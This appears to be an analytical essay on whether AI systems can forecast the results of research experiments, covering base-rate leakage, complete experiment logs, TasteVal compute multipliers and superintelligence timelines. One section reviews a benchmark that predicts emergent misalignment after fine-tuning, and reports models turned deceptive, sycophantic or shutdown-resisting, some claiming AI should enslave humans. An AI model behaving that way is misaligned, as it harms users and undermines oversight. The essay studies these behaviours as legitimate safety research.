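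Identifying the request cannot fully explain Opus 5.5's 82% accuracy. 26% of the ideas moved against the request, and Opus 5.5 was wrong on only 18% of all the ideas, so it was right on at least three in ten of those that moved against the request. Kimi K3 could have been wrong on all of them, because its 31% error rate exceeds 26%. A forecaster that identified the request nine times in ten and used no other information would also score 69% (0.9 × 74% + 0.1 × 26%).

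An idea's wording may reveal whether the model was asked for a good idea or a bad one. Only the prompt for bad ideas includes an instruction to give the motivation that a supporter of the change would give, and one idea that GPT-6 Astra wrote to worsen the dog breed program includes a sentence beginning "The motivation is". The forecasters hadn't seen either prompt, so they may not have known whether such a sentence suggested a good idea or a bad one.

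The content of an idea is probably a better clue, and using it takes some skill. A model asked for a bad idea has to predict that the idea will fail, so 74% is also how often the proposers correctly predicted whether their own ideas would raise or lower the score. A forecaster uses the same knowledge when it recognises a typical bad idea, such as removing common words from a program that identifies authors by their style. That knowledge is less useful to a laboratory whose agents are always trying to improve the score, because they have already left out the ideas they expect to fail.

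The leak could also raise R² and the expected gain from picking the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest. If every idea had moved the score by the same amount, the request alone would explain 24% of the variance. In that case, if Opus 5.5's predictions fully accounted for the request and were well calibrated, its R² among ideas from the same request would be about (0.49 − 0.24)/(1 − 0.24) = 0.33. The idea it ranked highest would then have an expected gain of 57% of the best idea's, down from 70%. Bansal and colleagues could check this by reporting R² separately for the two requests, as Hamill and Juras did for their two islands.

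Bansal and colleagues checked for self-preference and found that models were not, on average, more optimistic about their own ideas. This doesn't rule out the leak, because a model that recognised its own intentions would be too optimistic about the ideas it wrote to help and too pessimistic about the ones it wrote to harm, and these errors would cancel in the average.

Other results suggest that the strongest models do judge the ideas. Raising the reasoning level from lowest to highest increased Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49, and removing the code changes from the prompt lowered R² for the three best models, although most of the differences were within the margin of error. The models may also have read about these competitions in training. They could have learned from this which tricks tend to work, though not the result of a particular run.

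Some scores depend heavily on a few ideas. In one task, a program predicts which online requests for a free pizza succeeded. Fable 5.1 proposed using a column that names the giver, if known, which would reveal many of the answers. The score rose by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96σ and Kimi K3 a fall of 0.54σ. Each task has about 34 ideas, and this one accounts for roughly a fifth of the variance on its task. The R² for a single task is therefore imprecise. Opus 5.5's ranges from 0.39 on dog breeds to 0.94 on toxic comments.

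### The success rate of real research

The mix of requests largely determined how many ideas worked, so the 43% that improved the score is not an estimate of how often research succeeds. Fortune (2026) describes an AI agent that the researcher Andrej Karpathy left running for two days to speed up the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%.

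Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts 82% of successes and 82% of failures. On Karpathy's 700 experiments, it would recommend about 16 of the 20 successes and 122 of the 680 failures, so only 12% of its recommendations would work. Its accuracy would be 82%, compared with 97% for always predicting failure. It would still be useful because an agent that ran only the recommended experiments would run about a fifth of the total and find about four fifths of the improvements.

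The success rate can also change within a project. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) examined public logs of an agent that tries to improve the code behind machine-learning papers. With crashes and timeouts counted as failures, 70% of the agent's changes helped in the first two rounds and 43% from the sixth round on. Like code in an early round, a program from the middle of a leaderboard has plenty of room for improvement, so Bansal and colleagues' success rate for ideas meant to help may be closer to that of an early round.

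Forecasting also became harder in the later rounds. Ji and Ding showed language models pairs of proposed changes, most of them one success and one failure from the same starting program. They counted an answer only if the model gave it with the pair shown in both orders. Accuracy fell from 82.8% near the start of a project to 56.9% once three or more successful changes had accumulated. The falling success rate can't explain this drop, because most pairs contained exactly one success. Showing the models the outcomes of similar earlier changes raised the later accuracy to 83.5%.

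### Predicting with records of past experiments

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study led by Amazon, tested how much such records help, using 2,653 collected from nine research environments. Every experiment in an environment changes the same reference system, and the gain is measured against that system. Six environments concern the initial training of small language models, two concern further training in mathematics or coding, and one concerns how fast a model generates text.

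The researchers ran all the experiments themselves. A run that produces no valid gain stays in the log with its status. A setting that speeds up text generation but fails a quality check counts as producing no text, so it appears as a large loss.

Wang and colleagues do not report what share of the changes helped, but one of their measures gives a rough minimum. They score a selection of three changes out of 16 by its gains as a fraction of the gains from the best possible three, counting harmful changes as zero. If all helpful changes had the same gain, the score for random selection would roughly equal the share of changes that helped. Unequal gains would lower the score. Random selection scored 0.69 for text generation and 0.42 for coding, so at least about 69% and 42% of the test changes must have helped. It scored only 0.16 in one of the initial-training environments, where helpful changes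 may have been much rarer.

The main forecaster, Claude Opus 5, predicted the gain from changes it had not seen, with and without records of other changes in the same environment. The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 if the predicted and actual gains are in the same order. It also shows results for two simple methods that used the same records. Nearest neighbour predicts the median gain of the most similar past changes, and ridge regression predicts the gain from a weighted sum of the change's features.

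| Environment | Opus 5, no records | Nearest neighbour | Ridge regression | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, OLMo3 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Initial training, diffusion model | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Coding | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Text generation speed | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

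Records raised the average correlation by 0.27. Constant predictions can't produce a rank correlation, and averaging over environments keeps differences between them from raising the score. But each environment contains several kinds of change, and a forecaster could learn from the records which kinds usually help. Ridge regression, a simple method that learns only from such patterns in past results, averages 0.60, which is 0.17 below Opus 5 with records.

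Past success rates can mislead when the setting changes. Wang and colleagues also gave the forecasters 244 records from four environments and asked about a fifth. The forecasters' average correlation rose from 0.63 without records to 0.73 with them, while nearest neighbour's correlation fell to 0.36. In one case, nearest neighbour predicted that a variant of Muon, a training algorithm, would help, because most similar changes had helped elsewhere. The reference system in the fifth environment already used Muon, and the change made it worse. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without any records.

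Better rankings led to better choices. When Opus 5 picked three of 16 candidates, the gain it lost by missing the best one fell by an average of 58% with records from the same environment and 52% with records from other environments. In one environment, text generation, the simple methods did better than Opus 5 with records. Some of the differences are tiny. In the OLMo3 environment, the average gain lost fell from 0.0028 to 0.0007 bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Repeated runs of the unchanged reference system varied by about 0.005, so the candidate that scored best may often have done so by chance.

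Wang and colleagues then simulated a longer project by revealing recorded results one round at a time. Over eight rounds, the forecaster chose 24 experiments from 128 candidates. Starting with 244 records from the same environment raised the best gain it found by 15.8%, and starting with records from other environments raised it by 11.6%. The 24-experiment limit doesn't count the computing used to produce the initial records. If each experiment used the environment's average amount of computing, the 244 earlier ones would have taken about ten times as much as the 24 new ones. Records are therefore most valuable when a laboratory already has them or can reuse them in many projects.

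### Base rates in complete logs

The main base rate to check differs between the two datasets. In Bansal and colleagues' set, it is how often each request produced an improvement. That rate arises from the prompts and would disappear in ordinary research. In Wang and colleagues' set, it is how often each kind of change helped in each environment, which a laboratory could learn from its own records and use.

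When a log includes every run, failure can also be the most common answer. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on the results of 497,056 programs that AI agents had written for 17 Kaggle tasks. Of these programs, 52% crashed and another 7% ran out of time or were interrupted. The model then predicted the output of 1,700 new programs for the same tasks.

For programs that reported a validation score, the trained model's prediction was within 5% of the score in 78% of cases, compared with 19% for the better of two much larger models without the training. But predicting the median score of past programs at the same stage of the same task achieved this in 55% of cases. The trained model therefore missed about half as often as this baseline, which is a fairer measure of its skill than the comparison with the larger models.

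Keeping every result doesn't remove selection at earlier stages. Ko and colleagues left out five tasks on which their agents rarely made progress. On four of them, only 2–12% of runs finished properly, compared with 39% on the tasks they kept. Their results therefore provide little evidence about work that agents nearly always fail at. Language models also proposed all the experiments in both their log and the one Bansal and colleagues built, so the success rates may not apply to people's ideas.

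### What complete logs cost

Bansal and colleagues stopped each run after 15 minutes, so 288 runs would take at most 72 hours on one machine. Wang and colleagues used 171,862 hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $516,000 at the $3 an hour they assume. They estimate that a representative experiment costs $127, but the coding experiments averaged about $1,200 each. Asking Opus 5 to predict the results of 16 experiments cost about $6.

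A log costs more to produce when successes are rare. At Karpathy's success rate of 3%, a benchmark would need about 3,500 experiments to include 100 successes. At $127 each, the experiments would cost about $440,000.

Benchmark builders can save money by using experiments that would have been run anyway. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), AI agents ran 1,797 trials while trying to improve model training, and the record includes the failures. *TasteVal* (2026) takes 1,173 experiments from its own runs and asks models to predict the results, but it keeps only experiments that finished and received a score. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) uses 17,805 collected records of training runs. Collecting records is cheaper than producing them, but a collection can leave out runs that nobody shared.

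Complete logs are most practical in fields where experiments are cheap, results arrive quickly and a machine can measure them. Examples include software performance, computer simulation and A/B tests at companies that record every test. Some laboratory science may soon fit too. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), of the British research funding agency ARIA, describe AI systems connected to automated laboratories that design experiments, run them and process the results in a loop. Such a laboratory could easily store a forecast before each experiment. Nobody could run hundreds of clinical trials or school programmes just to build a benchmark, so forecasters in those fields will still depend on registries and on researchers who report what happened to every trial.

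## Predicting whether fine-tuning will make a model misaligned

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a language model on a narrow, flawed task makes it misbehave in many unrelated situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions about 20% of the time, and some of these answers claimed that AI should enslave humans.

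Developers usually discover that fine-tuning has made a model misaligned by auditing it after training. Chen and colleagues released AlignmentForecastBench in September 2026 to test whether a forecaster can predict the misalignment from the training data. Like Bansal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, they ran the experiments themselves and kept the null results. But most of the results are null, so a forecaster can get high accuracy by always predicting that fine-tuning won't cause misalignment.

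### What a forecaster has to predict

Each question names a model, a training dataset and one of 16 bad behaviours, such as deception, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) or resisting shutdown. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the behaviour more common. The questions number over 5,000 and cover 17 models and 32 datasets.

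Ten of the datasets each teach one bad behaviour in one field, such as sycophantic business advice. Six contain verified answers about subjects like astronomy and should do no harm. The other 16 come from two public collections of training conversations, and bad examples make up 10–50% of the data in ten of them.

To measure a behaviour, Chen and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer each. In one question, a user suggests putting their entire savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer calls this an excellent strategy. The model answers every question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after. The behaviour has emerged if the share of misaligned answers rises by a statistically significant amount and the average rise is greater than

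μ + K × σ.

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change when the same model trains on the six harmless datasets. The researchers set K separately for each model, so that harmless training would rarely count as harmful. If harmless data raised a model's rate by 0.2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K were 4, the rise would have to exceed 1.4 points.

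Fine-tuning every model on every dataset would have cost too much, so the benchmark covers 154 of the 240 model-dataset pairs in the training set and 27 of the 45 in the test set. The researchers dropped no case because of its outcome, although some providers' filters blocked the questions about dangerous requests. The missing pairs may make the sample less representative, but they don't bias it towards positive results the way publication does.

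The test pairs the five most capable models with nine datasets that the forecaster has not seen. The forecaster can learn only from 12 weaker models and other datasets, much as a developer would have to predict the behaviour of a new model from older ones. The behaviour emerged in 95 of the test's 426 questions (22%).

### Scores when most answers are no

A forecaster that always answers no is right 78% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore report AUROC and balanced accuracy, for which they resample the test so that half the answers are yes. They also compare their results with those of several simple forecasters, including some that always give the same prediction and one that uses each behaviour's base rate.

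Seventeen leading language models did poorly when the researchers simply gave them the details and asked for a probability, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. Balanced accuracy was 48.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.0% for Claude Fable 5, about the same as guessing. When the target models predicted their own behaviour, the AUROC was 0.448. The researchers' system, which combines a language model's reading of the dataset with past results, reached an AUROC of 0.801, a balanced accuracy of 69.7% and a Brier score of 0.134.

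The Brier score needs a suitable comparison. A forecaster that always says 50% scores 0.25, but one that always says 22% scores

(95 × 0.78² + 331 × 0.22²) / 426 = 0.173.

A developer wouldn't know the 22% in advance, but the behaviour emerged in 25% of the training cases, and always predicting 25% would score 0.174. The table compares several forecasters with both constant predictions. Inkling is an open model that the researchers also trained for the task.

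| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Skill relative to always 50% | Skill relative to always 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 22% | 0.50 | 0.173 | 31% | 0% |
| Inkling, untrained | 0.553 | 0.190 | 24% | −10% |
| Inkling, trained on reasoning | 0.542 | 0.177 | 29% | −2% |
| Inkling, trained on outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 | 34% | 5% |
| Base rate of each behaviour | 0.713 | 0.153 | 39% | 12% |
| Full system | 0.801 | 0.134 | 46% | 23% |

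Even the untrained Inkling appears to have considerable skill compared with always predicting 50%, but it does worse than always predicting 22%. Training on outcomes gives it only a small lead over the 22% baseline. The full system still clearly beats that baseline, though its skill score is half what it was against the 50% baseline.

Training Inkling on written reasoning improved its Brier score from 0.190 to 0.177, but its AUROC fell slightly. The model got no better at ranking the cases, so the improvement probably came from probabilities that fit the base rate better.

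Changing the definition of emergence also changes the Brier score. Chen and colleagues tried a definition that required a rise of at least 2 percentage points. Separately, they recalculated the thresholds without the harmless health dataset, because it was also a test dataset.

| Definition of emergence | Cases where the behaviour emerged | Best constant forecast | Full system | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
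| Original | 95 (22%) | 0.173 | 0.134 | 23% |
| Rise of at least 2 points | 81 (19%) | 0.154 | 0.118 | 23% |
| Thresholds without the health dataset | 103 (24%) | 0.183 | 0.140 | 24% |

The researchers present the drop in the system's Brier score from 0.134 to 0.118 as a sign that a stricter definition, if anything, improves the result. The AUROC did rise, to 0.828, but the constant forecaster's Brier score improved by about the same proportion as the system's. Adjusting for the base rate also removes the apparent worsening to 0.140 under the other change.

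### How much of the system's skill is a base rate

One of the system's four inputs, α, is the behaviour's base rate in the training cases. Two more come from reading the dataset. GPT-5 samples the data and writes a short report on any bad patterns, then Gemini 2.5 Pro rates how coherently the data pushes a model towards the behaviour in question. That rating is γ. The highest such rating across all the behaviours is B, which measures how strongly the dataset encourages any kind of misbehaviour. The last input, b, is how often the model chose the misaligned answer before fine-tuning. A logistic regression combines them into a probability q:

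log(q / (1 − q)) = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b.

Each input is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, the system predicts a 12% chance that the behaviour will emerge. Raising the behaviour's base rate by one standard deviation increases this to 27%, and raising both dataset ratings increases it to 48%. The two ratings almost always rise and fall together, so their separate weights mean little, and the negative weight on γ doesn't mean that data encouraging a behaviour makes that behaviour less likely.

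With only the behaviour's base rate as input, the system has a skill score of 12% relative to always predicting 22%. The score is 5% with the other three inputs and 23% with all four. The base rate therefore accounts for between half and four fifths of the system's skill, depending on whether it is added first or last.

The base rate alone also has a higher AUROC than any of the leading models the researchers prompted directly. Those models had a harder task, because their prompts didn't include how often each behaviour had emerged in the past. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol all four of the system's inputs, it ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.785. But the probabilities it gave were poor, and its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than that of always predicting 22%.

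Reading the data does help. The rating γ alone has an AUROC of 0.717, even though the models that produce it are older than many of the models that did worse when asked directly for a forecast. Asking a model to rate a dataset, then using a regression to calculate the probability, seems to work better than asking the model for the probability.

The base rate helps more with some decisions than others. A developer who has already chosen a dataset might want to know which behaviours to test for. Within a single dataset, the base rate alone has an average AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.841 for the full system, so the developer could do nearly as well with a list of the behaviours that usually emerge as with the full system.

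The base rate for a behaviour is the same for every dataset, so it can't help a developer choose a dataset that avoids that behaviour. Within a single behaviour, the system's AUROC is about 0.79, but a version that never reads the data scores 0.70. It does this by using b, the rate at which a model chose the misaligned answer before training, to tell the models apart. Models with a low b have more room for a measurable rise. A stricter test would fix both the behaviour and the model and vary only the dataset, although 27 pairs of model and dataset are too few to do this precisely.

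The system is weaker at predicting how models will differ. Three of its four inputs are the same for every model, so it mostly estimates how dangerous a dataset is in general.

A developer can also fine-tune a weaker, cheaper model first. When Chen and colleagues showed three leading models how weaker models had changed after training on the same dataset, the leading models' AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Results from a single weaker model provided most of the gain.

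### Where the 22% comes from

The researchers chose the datasets, so the 22% doesn't estimate how often ordinary fine-tuning causes harm. Suppose the system catches 70% of the cases where a behaviour emerges and gives a false alarm in 30% of the others, which is consistent with its balanced accuracy. It would issue about 166 warnings on the test, and 66 of them (40%) would be right. If the behaviour emerged in only 2% of a developer's cases, about one warning in 22 would be right. The developer might still accept that rate if the alternative were to audit every model.

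Small changes to a dataset can also alter the base rate. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of the prompts in three datasets, but not their content, reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 52.5%. If a similar change halved the share of positive cases in AlignmentForecastBench from 22% to 11%, always answering no would be right 89% of the time, and the best constant forecast would have a Brier score of about 0.10.

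The length of the training answers can also affect whether a model becomes misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad financial advice and then on good advice. Forty good examples seemed enough to reverse most of the misalignment, and later bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, more bad advice could make the model misaligned again. A forecaster that judges only whether advice is harmful would miss such effects.

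Base rates from weak models may not apply to strong ones. Betley and colleagues found that emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker recent models but affected about half of GPT-4.1's answers. In AlignmentForecastBench, the rates for the weaker and stronger models were similar, at 25% and 22%, but the two groups trained on different datasets, so this comparison doesn't establish whether the base rate depends on model strength.

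The scores are also uncertain because there are only nine test datasets, and six of them come from the same collection of conversations, UltraChat. When Chen and colleagues divided the models and datasets at random 200 times, the system's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

Some of the questions are easy, such as whether training on sycophantic advice will make a model more sycophantic. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) doesn't count this as emergent misalignment, which it defines as misbehaviour outside the subject of the training data. At most 22 of the 426 test questions are about the behaviour that the dataset was meant to teach. If the behaviour emerged in all 22, the rate for the remaining questions would be 18%.

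### From multiple-choice answers to conversations

A model that picks a misaligned answer from a list won't necessarily misbehave in conversation. Domingues and colleagues measured free-form answers instead, using 3,202 prompts that cover eight behaviours. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They also note that reported rates depend on the questions, the model used to grade the answers and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. Their experiments could give forecasters a second test, with up to 832 combinations of model, dataset and behaviour.

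Chen and colleagues tested whether their forecasts could help developers clean up training data. A language model used the forecasts to choose which conversations to remove from a set of 1,000 UltraChat conversations, and it removed 244. On the multiple-choice questions, misalignment rose less in all four models in the main comparison after training on the filtered data than after training on the full data. However, the rises were small even without filtering, and removing 244 conversations at random worked better still for GPT-4.1. Its average rise was 1.28 percentage points without filtering, 1.17 with the forecast-based filter and 0.73 with random removal. For Qwen3.5-4B, the filter worked much better than random removal.

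The researchers then audited GPT-4.1 with Petri, a tool in which one language model holds a long conversation with the model under test and another rates, from 1 to 10, how concerning the tested model's behaviour is. Across 1,500 conversations for each version, the average rating was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on the full data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The difference between the two fine-tuned versions is too small to distinguish from chance.

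These audits are a weak test of the forecasts. The unfiltered data had little measurable effect on the model's conversations, so a filter had little to prevent. A direct test would be to forecast the audit ratings for many fine-tuned models, including some trained on clearly harmful data.

### Null results in alignment research

Unlike AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark built from published alignment papers would depend on what researchers chose to report, and nobody knows how many null results they leave out. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues don't require preregistration, so they provide no list of experiments like the one Franco and colleagues used. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes such a list, along with a venue that would agree to publish the results whatever they were.

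The evidence on reporting is thin. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim, and only one met the standard for complete reporting. But only Navaie assessed the papers, and incomplete reporting doesn't necessarily mean that null results are missing.

Research on sparse autoencoders has produced two well-documented negative results. A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's internal activity down into many features, which researchers hope will match concepts people can understand. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features help with probing, which means training a simple classifier to detect something from the model's internal activity. They used 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising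 front-page headlines. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, once with sparse autoencoders among the options and once without. Adding sparse autoencoders made the results slightly worse on average under normal conditions, and gave no consistent advantage when training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

*Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that sparse autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a strong baseline, and then the advantage disappeared. With less careful comparisons, the work might easily have led to a positive paper, as with the weak baselines in fluid dynamics. The researchers knew of only two earlier studies in which sparse autoencoders had failed to help with a practical task, and they were surprised to find so few negative results.

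The other negative result never became a paper. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised in ways that were absent from the detector's training data. Simple probes worked almost perfectly, while probes built on sparse autoencoders did distinctly worse. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. It published the findings online among research notes that it "didn't consider a good fit for turning into a paper". An earlier Google DeepMind update also included replications and negative results that did not meet its standard for a paper.

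These cases show that alignment researchers share some null results, but a benchmark built from papers would miss those that appear only in blog posts. The null results that become papers may also be unusual. Nissen and colleagues argued that a null result is easier to publish when it contradicts something many people believe, and sparse autoencoders were already popular by 2025. Researchers might not write even a blog post about a null result for an obscure technique.

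The number of null results in such a benchmark would also depend on how its builders counted them. The paper by Kantamneni and colleagues could supply one question about whether sparse autoencoders help in general, or 113 questions about individual datasets. Under normal conditions, their procedure selected a sparse autoencoder for only 14 of the 113 datasets, so always predicting that it would not be selected would be right 88% of the time. With each dataset counted separately, this one paper could outweigh the headline results of dozens of positive papers.

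Drawing questions about emergent misalignment from published papers could reverse the most common answer. Domingues and colleagues list studies that produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on bad advice, cheating on harmless tasks and even unusual aesthetic preferences. Researchers who found no effect from a dataset had less reason to write a paper. A forecaster that always predicted misalignment would do very well on a benchmark that asked only about each paper's main dataset, but it would be right 22% of the time on AlignmentForecastBench.

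Including the control experiments from those papers would add null results but wouldn't fully solve the problem. Betley and colleagues, for example, also trained models on secure code, which did not make them misaligned. Suppose each paper supplies one harmful dataset that caused misalignment and one harmless dataset that didn't. A forecaster that predicted misalignment whenever the data looked harmful would have a balanced accuracy of 100%, but it could still be wrong about most harmful-looking datasets if the ones that had no effect went unpublished.

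## From a forecasting score to a claim about automated research

Forecasting benchmark scores are often used to argue that a model can speed up research, including research on AI alignment. The argument assumes that a model that can predict published results can also predict how untested ideas will turn out, that it can then choose good experiments, and that choosing good experiments can speed up research. Each assumption needs its own evidence, because one could hold for a model even if the next does not.

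| Claim | What goes wrong if the score is inflated | Evidence that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts published results | The model gets credit for the habits of researchers and journals | A clear lead over always predicting success, and over always predicting what the researchers hoped for |
| It predicts how untested ideas will turn out | Users expect far too many successes | Accurate forecasts for every experiment in a complete log or registry |
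| It chooses good experiments | Nobody notices that it would approve nearly every idea | Better results than experts get from the same budget |
| It speeds up research | Forecasts of AI progress treat the score as measured productivity | Faster progress on real problems than similar teams make without the model |

Complete logs and trial registries already provide some evidence that the newest models can predict untested ideas in machine learning and economics. Research agents face a further difficulty because they usually have to judge their own ideas. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a recent paper, propose five small, cheap experiments, predict the results and choose among them. The researchers then run every proposal, so the score also reflects the ideas an agent rejected. *rTaste* reports that the agents were weak at judging their own proposals.

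### Choosing experiments instead of predicting them

Deciding whether to run an experiment depends on how much it could gain as well as how likely it is to work. Suppose one change has a 90% chance of raising a score by 1 point and another has a 20% chance of raising it by 10. If the laboratory can discard changes that fail, the first gains 0.9 points on average and the second gains 2. A laboratory relying on a model that predicts only success or failure would choose the first.

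*TasteVal* directly tests how a model chooses experiments. It has eight unreleased AI research tasks, including selecting training data and training models to withstand adversarial prompts (inputs designed to make them misbehave). The model under test decides which experiment to run and interprets the results, but it can't write the code. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip, or after 120 hours in total.

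For comparison, 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent and the same budget, without using AI to design experiments. The best expert attempt on each task was the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the baseline needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is like reaching in about 17 hours of computing time the score that the best expert reached in 40.

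Base rate leakage can't produce this result. A model that expects every idea to work will spend its 40 hours on many that don't.

The multiplier is still imprecise. Its interval treats the expert attempts as fixed, although each task had only about three experts and another three might have set a different standard. The multiplier is also partly indirect, because *TasteVal* compares Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and then converts the ratio into expert units. However, comparing a model's average run with the best expert attempt favours the experts.

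Most of Opus 5.5's advantage over the experts was in speed. Its final improvement over a weak starting solution was only 14% larger than theirs. Each Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The tasks also suit models better than much research does, because each has a quick, reliable score that shows whether the last experiment helped. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the experts in the baseline could see their scores.

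Models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a gain was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A laboratory that relied on it could base later work on results that were due to chance.

### Were better forecasters better researchers?

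*TasteVal* also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from 120 of its runs, given the earlier experiments in each run and their scores. It divides each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. If those scores had changed by 0.02 on average and a model's prediction was off by 0.01, the scaled error would be 0.5.

| Forecast | Average scaled error |
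|---|---|
| Repeat the run's last score | 0.608 |
| Repeat the run's best score so far | 0.561 |
| Latest models (approximate) | 0.41 |
| Estimated minimum, given random variation | 0.211 |

The models' figure is inferred from the statement that they closed half the gap between the first row and the last. This figure gives a skill score of 33% relative to repeating the last score and 27% relative to repeating the best one. The models can clearly predict something about these experiments, but simple forecasts also do fairly well.

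It is unclear whether the models that forecast better also did better research, because the study does not report how the two scores correlate. Newer models did better on both, but they do better at most things, so this would happen even if forecasting contributed nothing to research. The timing is mild evidence against a close link. The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that, while prediction error fell by only about 0.05 a year. However, the prediction test covered fewer models and could have missed a recent acceleration.

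One variation came closer to testing cause and effect. The researchers made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often used the time to write down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its efficiency was 1.38 times that of the ordinary version, but the 95% interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no improvement. The model also read more widely, so any gain may not have come from the predictions. A cleaner test would give two copies of a model the same task and show only one a separate forecaster's predictions.

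### How the result moves a forecast of superintelligence

The AI Futures Model is a forecast of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. One of its inputs is how quickly AI systems improve in research taste (their judgement about what to investigate and how) as they become more capable. Experts have usually estimated this input by judgement, so even a rough measurement could be an improvement.

On *TasteVal*, the compute multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The forecasting model's existing settings, chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, imply a doubling about every 8 points. Replacing 8 with 4.6 moves the median date for superintelligence from 2030.5 to 2028.9 and raises the probability that it arrives before 2030 from 46% to 69%.

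A 10-point rise in the index multiplies research efficiency by 4.5 under the new setting and by 2.4 under the old one. But the 95% interval for the new setting is 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes the old value of 8, so the data are compatible with leaving the date unchanged.

The date depends on the trend in the multiplier, not on the figure of 2.3. The doubling time would not change if the tasks exaggerated every model's multiplier by the same factor, but it would be too short if they exaggerated newer models' multipliers more. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues, that it applies to research on a much larger scale than one chip, and that skills the benchmark leaves out, such as choosing which problem to work on, improve just as fast. The researchers call the results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts".

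Accuracy at predicting the results of published papers would be a much worse input to the forecasting model. This accuracy would rise as AI systems got better at guessing what researchers had hoped to find, and the forecasting model would count the increase as faster research.

The researchers also put their trend into an economic model of whether AI could sustain its own progress. In the model, progress is self-sustaining for most plausible values of another uncertain input if AI directs all research, but for at most the upper half of those values if a third of research spending still goes to people. Full automation still seems some way off. *rTaste* cites a 2026 risk assessment by the evaluator METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Bansal and colleagues note that most research agents don't rely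 on forecasts, because they run every candidate idea and keep the ones that work.

### Decisions from private laboratory records

The best models look weaker when they have to choose a single experiment in biology. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from private records of drug discovery and genomics research. An agent sees the records that existed when a laboratory had to make a decision, and says what it would do. Its score is the share of 20–22 criteria its answer meets, and the criteria come from what the laboratory decided.

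GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Across five agents, the pass rate was 47% for criteria about identifying what something is and 21% for those that required a choice or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

Private records reduce contamination and avoid selection by journals, but the benchmark's builders introduced another kind of selection by reworking tasks that a model passed too easily, which lowers the scores. The grading also counts the laboratory's choices as correct. In one task, all five agents preferred a different way of preparing DNA from the laboratory's, and they lost marks regardless of whether their method would have worked.

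Reilly and colleagues then selected five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence pointing Astra to evidence it already had. Astra then made the same choice as the laboratory in all five. Each task was run only once, so chance could explain part of the change, but Astra evidently knew enough to make those choices.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Opus 5.5's success on AI research tasks. On those tasks, it proposed about 24 experiments per run and could learn from each one, whereas each biology task required one decision without feedback. A model could be efficient over a whole project and still be poor at choosing any single experiment.

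### A judge that rarely says no

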